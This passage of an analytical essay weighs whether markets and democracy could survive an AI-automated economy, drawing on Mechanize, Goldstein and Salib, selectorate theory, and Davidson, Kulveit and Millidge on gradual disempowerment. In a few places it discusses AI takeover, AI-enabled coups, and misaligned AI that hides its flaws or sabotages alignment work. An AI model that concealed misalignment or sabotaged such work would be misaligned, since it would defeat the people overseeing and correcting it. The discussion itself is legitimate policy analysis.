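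Very fast growth would make cautious countries fall behind faster. If the leading economy grew at 20% a year, it would become two and a half times as rich as a neighbour that held back for just five years. If the neighbour kept growing at 2%, the eighteenfold gap would arrive in about 18 years instead of 100. The economists' forecasts in the first section give little reason to expect such growth soon, but nobody can rule it out once machines do most of the work, including research.

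### Is full automation inevitable?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay, published on its website, ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The company gains if talented people believe that somebody else will do the work anyway. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't refute it.

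The essay compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put up barriers, but these only delay its arrival. Its main evidence is how often inventors and societies reach the same result independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they met a civilisation that had developed separately for over 10,000 years but also had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army.

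Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have restricted some technologies, but argue that those technologies had good substitutes or offered no quick advantage. A country can do without nuclear energy because it can burn coal or gas, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning would take decades to bring any competitive benefit, so one generation of restraint proves little. They expect AI to bring large gains in almost every industry, and conclude that a country that refused it would quickly fall behind.

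They also reject the hope of building only AI that assists people. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, they argue, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They welcome this future because they expect it to bring abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend people's lives.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people often invent something and then don't use it. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on toys but not on carts. Drago, who has a business interest as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, also calls the Mechanize argument unfalsifiable. If people give up a technology, the argument's defenders can always say that the technology's advantage was not decisive. That is a fair complaint about the Mechanize essay, but the Aztec example is weaker evidence against Dafoe's theory, because isolated societies can develop differently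 until a stronger competitor arrives, as the Spanish did in Mexico.

Renewable energy is the better example, because subsidies kept wind and solar power alive for decades until they could compete with coal. Drago hopes for something similar with AI that makes workers more productive, and wants people to build it now, while ordinary workers still have money to spend on it. This could well change the next few decades, but it is harder to see how such AI would survive in Restrepo's limit, where a human adds almost nothing to what the machines can do alone.

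Kulveit objects that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. The essay's examples of failed control support this objection. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. In both cases one government tried to hold back knowledge that people elsewhere wanted, which is much harder than keeping an agreement among the main producers. The examples are therefore poor evidence that such an agreement must fail, though they don't show that it would succeed.

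Even if the outcome were inevitable, people would still have choices about how to reach it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who broadly accepts technological determinism, compares how countries left the British Empire. All of them were going to become independent, but Canada and Australia withdrew slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands died, millions lost their homes, and the border disputes continue. The essay also mentions the Amish, who have kept their way of life despite modern incentives to give it up. The United States government prevents richer neighbours from seizing their farms, which in effect meets Assadi's first condition, but a country would lack that protection.

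### Technologies that societies delayed or refused

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected cases of restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. Maas argues that people underestimate how common such restraint is because they tend to forget the weapons that states didn't build, or assume afterwards that those weapons could never have worked.

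Some of the cases are weak evidence about AI. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, so they weren't choosing to give up an advantage. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. A case is more relevant if the technology worked, rivals could have built it, and a government refused it despite expecting it to be useful.

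The abandoned nuclear programmes come closest to this, though some of the countries, such as South Korea, could rely on American protection instead of their own weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. A country that gave up advanced AI would need a comparable substitute, perhaps an ally that shared the benefits and guaranteed its security.

Maas's Verfassungsblog essay also notes that restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. These conditions are weaker or absent in AI. Companies can sell each improved model, so no one has to fund decades of research without revenue, and many firms in several countries are doing the work.

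Maas counts the Tokugawa policy on firearms as a success for restraint, while Dafoe emphasises how it ended. A determinist might set such cases aside, arguing that societies suffer for their mistakes much sooner under modern capitalism than they did in the premodern world. In the later essay *No True Scotland*, Maas answers that historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so nobody can clearly separate the societies that count as evidence from those that don't. This is a good reason to keep the old cases, but those from isolated societies deserve less weight, because they show what people do without rivals, and the argument about AI is about what people can do when they have them.

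Most of these cases concern whether to have a technology at all, but voters may want something much more modest. Barnett and colleagues allow that governments may be able to delay or regulate how people use a technology. A country could automate its factories as fast as any other and still require human judges in criminal trials, forbid automated policing, or give every citizen shares in the machines. Rivals could exploit such a rule only to the extent that it slowed growth or weakened defence, and requiring human judges might have very little effect on either. A heavy tax on the machines' owners would be riskier, because they could move their investment to a country that taxed them less.

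## The argument that markets and democracy can adapt

Elected governments already regulate markets and change rules that work badly. They might do the same for AI, by requiring judges to be human or giving citizens shares in the machines, without anyone first designing a new political system. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that liberalism is the best way to govern a society transformed by AI, even one spread across many planets. By liberalism they mean a market economy under democratic government, with elections, separated powers and individual rights.

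Social scientists' standard arguments for markets and for democracy each hold only under certain conditions. Goldstein and Salib ask of each argument whether advanced AI, explosive growth or the settlement of space would remove those conditions. They conclude that most of the arguments survive and several become stronger.

They defend liberal democracy by comparing it with the alternatives. They imagine a small group of well-meaning people who could seize power and steer society towards a future half as good as the best possible one. If the plan has a 20% chance of success and failure is worth nothing, its expected value is 10% of the best possible. A liberal society certain to reach 45% would be a much better choice. A critic therefore has to show both that democracy might fail and that some other system would do better. But the example assumes that the liberal society will last, which Kulveit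 and colleagues doubt.

### Markets

The argument for markets starts from the claim that people know much about their own needs and work that they can't easily put into words. They reveal this knowledge only when they choose between real products at real prices. An AI planner could process far more data than Soviet planners, but it would still need a way to get this knowledge.

Under ideal conditions, competitive markets also reach an outcome that even a perfect planner could not improve for one person without making someone else worse off. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to bring real markets closer to this ideal, because checking quality, detecting fraud and enforcing contracts should become cheaper. A government could also set a pollution tax more accurately if AI measured the damage.

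A market responds to what people want only as far as they can pay for it. If a thousand owners received nearly all income, an economy could be perfectly efficient while producing mostly what those thousand wanted. Goldstein and Salib accept that greater wealth can fail to bring greater welfare, and they rely on taxes and transfers to correct this, so their case for markets depends on their case for democracy.

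### What elections would still be good for

They discuss five arguments for democracy and concede that AI may weaken one, the epistemic argument. This is the idea that a large group of voters can judge better than its individual members. If each voter is right 55% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time. If new forecasting tools made each voter right 99% of the time, majority voting could raise accuracy by at most one percentage point.

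The argument from public goods looks stronger. A public good, such as a scientific discovery, benefits everyone once it exists. Selectorate theory, developed by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, explains why democratic leaders supply more public goods than dictators do, without assuming that they are kinder. It assumes that leaders want to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone who has a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader must keep.

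Suppose the leader of a country of 100 people has 100 units of money to spend. The leader can divide it among supporters or buy a public good worth 3 units to each person.

| Supporters the leader needs | Payment to each supporter | Value of the public good to each | Leader's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 3 | Payments |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | Payments |
| 34 | 2.9 | 3 | Public good |
| 51 | 2.0 | 3 | Public good |

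The public good is worth 300 to the country and the payments only 100, yet a leader who needs five supporters will choose the payments. The leader may not even have to pay each supporter the full 20. If any five of the 100 people can form a coalition, a supporter who defects to a challenger has about a one in twenty chance of joining the next one, and so has good reason to stay loyal for less.

Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why AI would change these incentives. But the result depends on public goods becoming more valuable as budgets grow. If AI multiplied the budget by ten and the public good were still worth 3, the leader could give each of 51 supporters almost 20 and leave the other 49 people with nothing. Goldstein and Salib cite Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, who argue that public goods will matter even more in the future. If that is right, the incentives should remain.

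Democracy also lets elites make believable promises to share wealth, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. But elites need to make such promises only while they have reason to fear the public, and AI might remove that reason.

The argument from error correction assumes much less about voters than the epistemic one. They need only notice that things are going badly and remove the government, without knowing which policy is best. Suppose each new government has an even chance of choosing a good policy, elections come every four years, and voters remove a government with a bad policy three times out of four. A spell of bad policy then lasts about 11 years on average, even though voters choose replacements no better than chance. A ruler nobody can remove might keep the same policy for life, and future rulers may live much longer. Goldstein and Salib think error correction will become more valuable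 because AI widens the range of possible futures and makes good policy harder to identify in advance.

People who think markets and democracy can adapt also argue that democracy would still help a society compromise. A future society might include enhanced humans, digital copies of human minds and AI systems of many designs. Its members could disagree more deeply than people do now and have more destructive weapons. Legislatures would give them a place to bargain, and rights would protect the groups that lost a vote.

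These are good reasons to want democracy to continue, but they don't show that it will. A practice can become more valuable to the public while the people in charge lose their reasons to maintain it.

### The reply to gradual disempowerment

Goldstein and Salib, replying to Kulveit and colleagues, start from the observation that voters do not want to starve. The unemployed are usually a minority that other voters can ignore, but if AI displaced most workers, a majority would need help and could vote for it.

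Goldstein and Salib also question whether wages would collapse. Employers might still hire people if computing power could earn more in other uses, but they would stop if the gap in intelligence between AI and people grew so wide that explaining a job to a person cost more than the work was worth. In that case, they suggest, enhancing human abilities would be profitable.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could stay well off and still lose their influence over the economy. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would give people money to spend, so they would remain the economy's main customers even if machines made everything.

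How far this works depends on the tax rate. In the earlier example, a 30% tax on non-wage income left the public with 37% of all income. The public would receive more than half only if the tax exceeded 44%. A tax at that rate would raise about 40% of output, and several European governments already collect more than that.

Even then, customers mostly influence which goods are sold to them. A household can choose between two holidays, but its spending has little influence on whether the owners of the machines invest their share in hospitals or in more data centres. The reply is therefore convincing about material security but less so about civilisation's long-run direction.

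Goldstein and Salib add that who owns AI depends partly on tax policy. If public payments are generous enough for households to save, ordinary people can buy stakes in AI companies. The state would then depend on many citizens for its revenue, and would lose money if they refused to pay taxes or threatened to shut down production, much as it does in a strike today.

The comparison with a strike works only for some kinds of ownership. Workers can walk out whenever enough of them agree to. Someone who owns a small part of an AI company through a pension fund can't switch off its data centres or withhold its taxes, which the company pays before it distributes any profit. Citizens would have something like a striker's leverage if they controlled the machines directly, but a dividend alone would not give them that.

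### Taxing a narrowly owned industry

Goldstein and Salib doubt that narrow ownership would be a disaster in a country that is already democratic. If a single private company owned all the AI, they argue, a majority could vote to take it over, tax it heavily or regulate it. Growth would slow and a few voters would lose, but most would gain, so the policy could last. As evidence, they note that rich democracies have long kept high marginal tax rates on top earners. *Liberalism Forever*, a podcast interview summary from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports that they consider inequality a comparatively boring problem because taxes and transfers can solve it. They oppose special taxes on AI, such as a tax on computing.

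One difficulty is that small groups usually organise better than large ones. A tax that took $100 billion from one company and shared it among 250 million adults would give each $400. The company would have reason to spend billions lobbying against it, while few voters would give up even an afternoon to support it. This imbalance should shrink as people lose wages to AI. In the example economy, the tax provides 270 of the public's total income of 370, so voters would be defending most of their income.

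Dorrell points out in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that capital can also move abroad. Taxes on employment supplied about 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue. If wages disappeared, both governments would have to replace that revenue by taxing profits and property, which are easier to move. Economists at the International Monetary Fund modelled a 15% tax on capital income in Britain and found that it raised many households' incomes but cost households as a whole more than twice what it collected. If AI speeds up growth, a tax that discourages investment could cost even more.

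Dorrell also warns that a government funded by a few large technology companies might start to serve them. If the firms can leave or threaten to stop production, they may have more influence over the tax than voters do. Voters are in a much better position if the firms' data centres and customers are fixed in one country.

### Four answers to who owns the AI

Goldstein and Salib complain that Kulveit and colleagues say little about who will own AI, and they list four possibilities. They do not work through each one, but their reply is much stronger under some than under others.

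A government that owns a single dominant AGI needs neither taxpayers nor private investors, so voting is almost the only thing that makes it listen to the public. Goldstein and Salib dispute that taxing private AI would turn a country into something like an oil state, but they accept that a state can stop caring about its citizens when it owns the source of its income. They cite Norway as a country that has stayed responsive despite large, quasi-nationalised resources. But Norway depends on private companies to extract its oil, and a government with its own AGI might not need such companies.

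A handful of companies might instead sell similar AGIs and compete fiercely. Competition would lower prices, so customers would get more of the benefit. A government in dispute with one supplier could also turn to another. The companies would still share an interest in low taxes and could lobby for them together.

In the third possibility, which suits the argument best, ordinary people and small firms own many cheap models that are nearly as good as the leading ones and do most of the valuable work. The government collects its taxes from millions of owners who can each stop their own machines. This requires broad access to chips and electricity as well as to models, because a free model gives its user little independence if only three companies have the computers to run it.

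In the last case, billions of AI agents own themselves and sell their work to buy energy and computing. They become the main taxpayers and probably the main customers, so a government concerned about revenue has reason to please them. People keep their votes and whatever property they already have. Of the four cases, this is closest to the economy that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Goldstein and Salib would give such agents legal rights and duties, so that they would have something to lose by breaking the law. That might keep the peace between them and people, but it would also confirm the agents' claim to a large part of the economy.

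### Was Marx wrong for reasons that still apply?

Karl Marx saw downward pressure on wages, growing accumulation of capital and increasing concentration of power in nineteenth-century industrial economies. He predicted a crisis and called for a new kind of society. Goldstein and Salib argue that he failed to consider how existing institutions would respond. Democracies built welfare states and broke up Standard Oil, which dominated the American oil industry. Wages are now far higher than in Marx's time, inequality is lower and more people share political power. Nobody could have predicted most of the details, including the jobs that replaced coal mining. Goldstein and Salib think many warnings about the far future repeat Marx's mistake.

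The comparison is a good reason to distrust anyone who extends a trend for a century. It is weaker evidence that reform will follow again, because industrial workers won their reforms while employers and armies still needed them. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that factories brought workers together in cities, where they could organise and strike.

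Some of the reforms did not depend on liberal government. Otto von Bismarck gave German workers health insurance in 1883, when the elected parliament could not dismiss him as chancellor. He did it largely to draw workers away from socialism, so fear of organised workers can explain the reform better than democracy can.

Goldstein and Salib also mention electrification, the atomic age and the digital revolution, all of which liberal societies survived. But employers still needed workers throughout these changes, so none of them shows what happens when that need ends. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) gives reasons to expect AI to differ from earlier automation, including its ability to take over cognitive work and to spread quickly around the world. Carvalho considers an age of abundance and freedom possible, and treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail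 risk (unlikely but very harmful).

The Marx comparison is more useful for the next few decades, while most people can still withhold their labor. Dorrell gives two examples. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. American dockworkers struck the following year and won protection against fully automated equipment, although employers refused to ban automation altogether. Both groups succeeded because they could stop work that their employers needed. Unions and legislatures may use this leverage to secure lasting rules before it disappears.

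### What makes a vote count?

The most serious objection to Goldstein and Salib is that selectorate theory, in the form they use, assumes that soldiers, police and officials will obey the law rather than a president who has lost an election. A democratic leader needs 51 supporters out of 100 because the law requires it and these people obey the law. If machines do their jobs, a defeated president may need only the cooperation of whoever controls the machines. If five people control them, the leader is back in the first row of the table and can pay them 20 each. A president who controls the machines alone can keep the whole 100, and will not spend it on a public good worth 3.

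Goldstein and Salib are aware of the problem. According to Forethought, they discussed in the interview how loyal AI officials and armies could make autocracy more competitive, because a ruler would no longer need a human winning coalition. Their argument about taxing a single company has the same weakness. A majority can easily vote to take over the company that makes the army's robots, but the company might be able to stop anyone from enforcing the decision.

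Later work on selectorate theory strengthens the objection by treating the size of the winning coalition as something leaders can change. Smith (2023), one of the theory's original developers, finds that changes in a country's institutions depend on whether its leader has more to fear from the masses or from the elite. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010) describe two main options for a leader who fears a revolt. The leader can buy off potential rebels with more public goods, or cut the public goods that help people organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, they find that the choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. Governments that can raise money with little work from their citizens are more likely to respond with repression.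 A government funded by the output of machines could be in that position.

Goldstein and Salib offer two partial answers. The first is that technology may make surveillance powerful, but it may also make weapons cheap. Bostrom has suggested that ordinary citizens could one day obtain very destructive weapons. Rulers might then fear the public more than they do now, and have more reason to share wealth in a way that people could trust.

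The threat of mass destruction might make a ruler cautious, but it is a poor substitute for elections. A dozen fanatics with a weapon of mass destruction would frighten a ruler as much as a majority would, and the ruler could not satisfy every group that might obtain one. Watching everyone closely might seem safer to the ruler than sharing power. The threat is also far too crude to settle a tax rate or a school budget.

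The second answer is that AI agents may have goals of their own. The agents that guard the ruler and run the ministries might own very little and want a share of the country's wealth. The ruler would then have to bargain with them, as earlier elites had to bargain with the poor. But the agents might bargain only for themselves. They might accept computing power from the ruler and place no value on clean air or hospitals.

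This answer also requires that the AI agents not be perfectly obedient. AI developers are trying to build systems that do what their users intend. If they succeed and the user is the ruler, the agents will make no demands of their own, and the ruler will have nobody to bargain with.

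## The argument that owners and officials will keep control of their AI

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes a general objection to Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that if AI systems do what their owners and the officials in charge of them want, some people will still decide what happens. He concludes that humanity as a whole is likely to lose control only if AI is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't do what its developers or users intend. Otherwise, the main danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power.

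Davidson wrote the post as rough notes after a couple of days with the paper. Kulveit, Duvenaud and their co-author David Krueger replied in the comments. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power to technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Duvenaud is much more pessimistic about the outcome, whatever its cause. He puts the chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, according to Wiblin's summary of their interview.

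### Who would get the income and give the orders

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages. If machines then do all the work for no pay, all national income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can use AI to invest it as skilfully as anyone. The law might let AI systems earn wages, but Davidson expects these to stay low. Anyone can build more chips and run more copies of an AI worker, so competition would push its pay down towards the cost of running it. An AI that spent all its pay on computing could not save money to buy up the economy. If some systems earned more, governments could tax that income at over 50% and give the money to people.

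One commenter answered that competition also pushes companies' revenue towards their costs, yet some companies earn a little extra, reinvest it and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson granted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs but expected them to come close. Even a small gap between wages and running costs could matter over a long period. Suppose AI systems start with a thousandth of people's wealth and reinvest all their returns, while people spend some of theirs, so that the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth grows by 5% a year. The two would be equal after about 140 years.

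The argument about the state concerns the few countries and companies that lead in AI, which Davidson thinks are controlled by dozens of people. If these people's AI systems served them honestly, the systems would warn them in good time that they were about to lose power. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes it easier to punish cheating and keep an agreement. At worst, Davidson suggests, they could sit in a bunker while their AI delegates competed on their behalf, then come out and take charge of whatever the delegates had won.

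Davidson also disputes that handing decisions to AI is a loss. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an AI that served their interests well could give them more control over events than they have now. He adds that society can deal with a gradual problem as it appears, whereas it might notice a coup or an AI takeover too late. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people's influence shrinks as the problem grows, voters who waited for clear evidence might get it too late to act on it.

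### Coups, slow concentration and general disempowerment

Davidson is more worried about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power illegally. He wrote about them with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson accepts that power could also become concentrated without a coup, much as Drago and Laine describe, but expects a coup to concentrate it further.

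| | Who ends up in control | Does anyone set out to seize power? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | A small group of people | Yes, that group |
| Slow power concentration | Leading owners and officials | No |
| General disempowerment | No person or group | No |
| AI takeover | AI systems | Yes, the AI systems |

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes AI gaining power from people losing it, and asks what would have to be true for the first to cause the second. Davidson answers that AI could do nearly all the work and make most decisions while the people it serves stay in control.

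Davidson's objection weakens the prediction that humanity will lose control, but leaves the prediction about ordinary voters mostly intact. The difference between slow concentration of power and general disempowerment may matter little to most citizens, since their votes would have little effect in either case. It matters more for remedies, because people can try to persuade, remove or divide a small group that holds power, but have no one to approach if nobody holds it.

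### Whom would a ministry's AI obey?

Kulveit mainly replies by asking whom a government's AI is aligned to. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become something close to a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects officials and citizens to resist that. If it serves the state as an institution, the people at the top may end up approving decisions they neither made nor understand. Kulveit also thinks leaders are already less powerful than Davidson assumes, because the person nominally in charge of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it.

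A tax office might, for example, run on AI with instructions to collect what the law requires. If a minister wants to spare a flooded region, the system will refuse unless the law changes. This refusal and the next hundred may all be correct. But after twenty years the minister may have no staff who could run the office any other way, even though nobody has taken power from the minister and the AI has done what the institution built it to do.

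Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's instructions, and why an AI that served the state would neglect the state's official purpose of protecting its people. This is a strong reply if one person can change the instructions. But a country that fears coups will want to prevent any one person from doing so, perhaps by requiring the legislature, the courts and the president to agree on any change. That rule would also make it harder to correct a system that was slowly excluding all three from power.

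The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says people can lose power even if AI does what its developers want and resolves conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. Davidson thinks that with such AI, gradual disempowerment would be much less worrying than AI that seeks power. If "aligned" instead means carrying out what humanity would want after full reflection, Kulveit agrees that disempowerment requires misalignment. But the claim is then true almost by definition, and it gives no reassurance about the systems companies are likely to build.

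### How kings lost their power

Kulveit uses the British monarchy to show that formal power can fade. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, descends from offices that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he decides neither the rates nor the spending.

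A critic in the comments replied that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and fought the civil wars of 1642 to 1651 to keep his power. Parliament ordered his public execution, as the London Museum's *Why Charles I was executed* recounts. James II lost his throne in 1688, and his successor accepted tighter limits. After the French beheaded Louis XVI, the critic argues, British monarchs gave up their remaining power because they could see what might happen if they refused. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in the rest, which is much closer to the usual picture of an AI revolt.

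The critic also blames the king for the unpopular taxes that led to the American Revolution, but this example supports the opposite conclusion. According to The SAIS Observer's *Monarchs, Magnates, and Minions* (2025), George III was asserting Parliament's authority over the colonies, not the Crown's. Charles I had tried to raise taxes without Parliament's consent in 1626, but long before 1776 Parliament had established that the Crown needed its consent.

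Revolt established that Parliament could overrule the king, but much of the later decline in royal power was quiet, because using the remaining powers no longer worked. In 1834 William IV dismissed the prime minister, Lord Melbourne, as the law allowed, and appointed Robert Peel. Peel failed to win a majority at the next election and resigned within months. The king had to take Melbourne back, and no monarch has dismissed a government since. Kulveit is therefore right about the later stage, and the critic is right about the earlier one.

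The example is still an imperfect guide to AI, because kings lost power to other people, the ministers and members of Parliament who wanted it for themselves. It shows that the person at the top can become a figurehead, but not that an institution can run without anyone in charge. Another commenter adds that medieval kings were never as powerful as they claimed, because they depended on the goodwill of their nobles.

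### Leaders who trade away later control

Krueger thinks that even the most powerful people could choose to give up control. A leader might agree to let an AI take over after a hundred years in return for being rich and powerful until then. If a leader cares 3% less about each year than about the one before, everything after the first century makes up only about 5% of what the leader cares about. Any deal that made the first century more than 5% better would seem worthwhile. Each leader who accepted would also put pressure on the others to do the same, since those who refused might lose too much power in the short run to have any later.

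Davidson objected that this story involves misalignment, because a leader with aligned AI could hand over to a system that kept pursuing the leader's aims. Krueger denied this and said the trouble comes from hard trade-offs and short-sighted choices. But his deeper worry is that the safest AI may perform much worse than the alternatives, so people who know how to build it may still use less trustworthy AI to keep up with their rivals. Davidson accepts that competition could lead people to hand power to misaligned AI. The two mostly differ on how strong the pressure would be and how easily leaders could agree to resist it. Krueger notes that even when cooperation would benefit everyone, there may be no obviously right way to divide the gains.

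Davidson also tried to write the most convincing version of the story he was criticising. In it, about twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs. Their systems do not seek power, but they use more than 99% of the resources people entrust to them for purposes that nobody values. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, and many stop wanting AI that tells them the truth. Countries fail to agree on limits because neither side can check the other's AI. An inspecting system would need to see all the training data and code, but the host country would first have to trust the inspector.

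He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He argues that if AI were roughly aligned with people, millions of AI researchers could quickly improve its alignment. If it were badly misaligned, it might hide the problem or sabotage the work, which is the more familiar danger of power-seeking AI. He also expects power to be concentrated in fewer hands than in the story, which would make agreement easier. But that agreement would be among the people who had replaced voters, so it should not reassure voters much.

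### Ownership without control

Davidson's economic argument depends on people owning a good part of the AI economy. Duvenaud replied that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Another commenter pointed out that AI systems face at least the same barriers, so the rules favour well-connected people over everyone else, which again suggests power concentration.

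Duvenaud's example is now partly out of date. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and OpenAI may follow as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But the public is buying late. OpenAI was valued at over $80 billion in November 2023, when its board tried to remove its chief executive, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. It is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, about fifteen times as much. Some of the increase is money that investors put in, but ordinary savers missed nearly all the rest.

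Kulveit adds that property is only as safe as the state that protects it. Davidson answers that this is already true. Duvenaud responds that wages limit the damage, because a worker who loses all their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone some money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. This income wouldn't depend on a new vote every year, though people would still need courts to defend it.

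Millidge (2025) argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that owners could lose their position even if nobody took their property. Landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor figures. Factories replaced land as the valuable kind of capital, and most of the growth went to new firms. An investor with shares in every existing business would have missed much of that growth, just as today's index funds miss most start-ups.

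A small loss of share adds up quickly when an economy grows fast. Suppose that in each round of growth, output doubles and the original owners keep 90% of their previous share. After ten rounds, the economy is about 1,000 times larger and the owners are 357 times richer, but their share has fallen from 100% to 35%.

Millidge expects independent AI agents to collect much of the rest. This depends on whether the agents serve their owners. As one commenter observed, if AI served its owners faithfully, it would be as if the aristocrats had started with industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Millidge's own remedy relies on a similar distinction, allowing AI that follows human instructions but preventing populations of AI agents that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. So the argument is strong against the idea that property alone will protect people, but weaker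 against Davidson, who assumes that the AI is loyal.

Another of Millidge's reasons applies even if the AI is loyal. Shareholders have little control over a company's managers, because the managers know far more about the company and can concentrate on it. Anthropic's share structure also gives public shareholders almost no legal control. The filing of October 26, 2026, creates five classes of shares, and the public can buy only Class A, which can never carry more than 49.9% of the total vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

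A single Class F share carries the other 50.1% and belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. Another single share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up, choose a majority of the board. Neither share gives its holder any of the profits. The filing warns that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote." Their votes would matter if most of the founders could not agree, because the Class F share would then follow the split of the Class A votes.

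The founders together own about 10% of the company, based on The Paypers' figures. If they give away 80% of that, as each has pledged, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the votes. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, but the trust's power has no end date. Other companies also separate ownership from control. Elon Musk has a right to about 42% of SpaceX's cash flows and controls more than 80% of its votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026).

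Anthropic's structure supports Davidson's argument as well as Millidge's, because the people who can decide what the company builds are identifiable humans, namely its founders and trustees. Power is concentrated in their hands, at least for as long as they can enforce their decisions.

It is less certain that they can keep control. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to TIME, pressure from Microsoft, other investors and the staff brought him back within five days, and two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then resigned. The board's legal right was not enough to make its decision last. Some of the pressure came from employees the company needed, so AI that did their work would weaken their leverage but not the investors'.

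Anthropic's founders can outvote investors but still need money. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and its cash and short-term investments at $132 billion. About $70 billion of the commitments falls due within a year. Suppliers and lenders could therefore have considerable influence without voting.

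### Living well without ruling

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, agrees with Millidge that people will probably lose their dominance but doubts that this would be bad. In a comment on Millidge's essay, he points out that many individual aristocrats gained from industrialisation even as their class declined, and some became industrialists. He also thinks that advanced AI systems may deserve moral concern and a share in deciding the future, as each generation of children does. He admits that few people hold this view now but expects it to become more popular.

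Barnett argues that the law could keep people safe. The rest of society combined could easily kill any one person or take what they own, but most people don't live in fear of this because the law protects them. Retired people live on savings and pensions without working, and he thinks humanity could do the same among more powerful AI systems. People would then have material security, but others would decide the long-run direction. People would also have little means of restoring their rights if the law changed.

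The record of the aristocracy is less reassuring than Barnett suggests. One commenter on Millidge's essay noted that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, but another replied that people tend to notice the families that survived and forget those that lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform. Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles in the eighteenth century, about 2% of its population, and far fewer people live on inherited estates today.

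The comparison with retired people also overlooks workers' personal interest in keeping pensions safe, since they expect to grow old. AI systems would have no such interest, because they would never become human. They might still want secure property for their dealings with one another, and might worry that a law against one group could later threaten them. But a society can protect property in general while making an exception for a group it no longer needs. In August 1789, the French National Assembly abolished some of the nobles' feudal rights without compensation, and about three weeks later it declared property sacred and inviolable.

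## What oil states show about governments that do not depend on taxpayers

The prediction that governments will neglect people they do not need is based mainly on oil states. Beblawi's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987) describes Arab states where oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue but employed only 2% to 3% of workers. In the automated economy of the earlier example, wage earners supplied a tenth of revenue, so its government would need its workers about as little as these oil states needed theirs.

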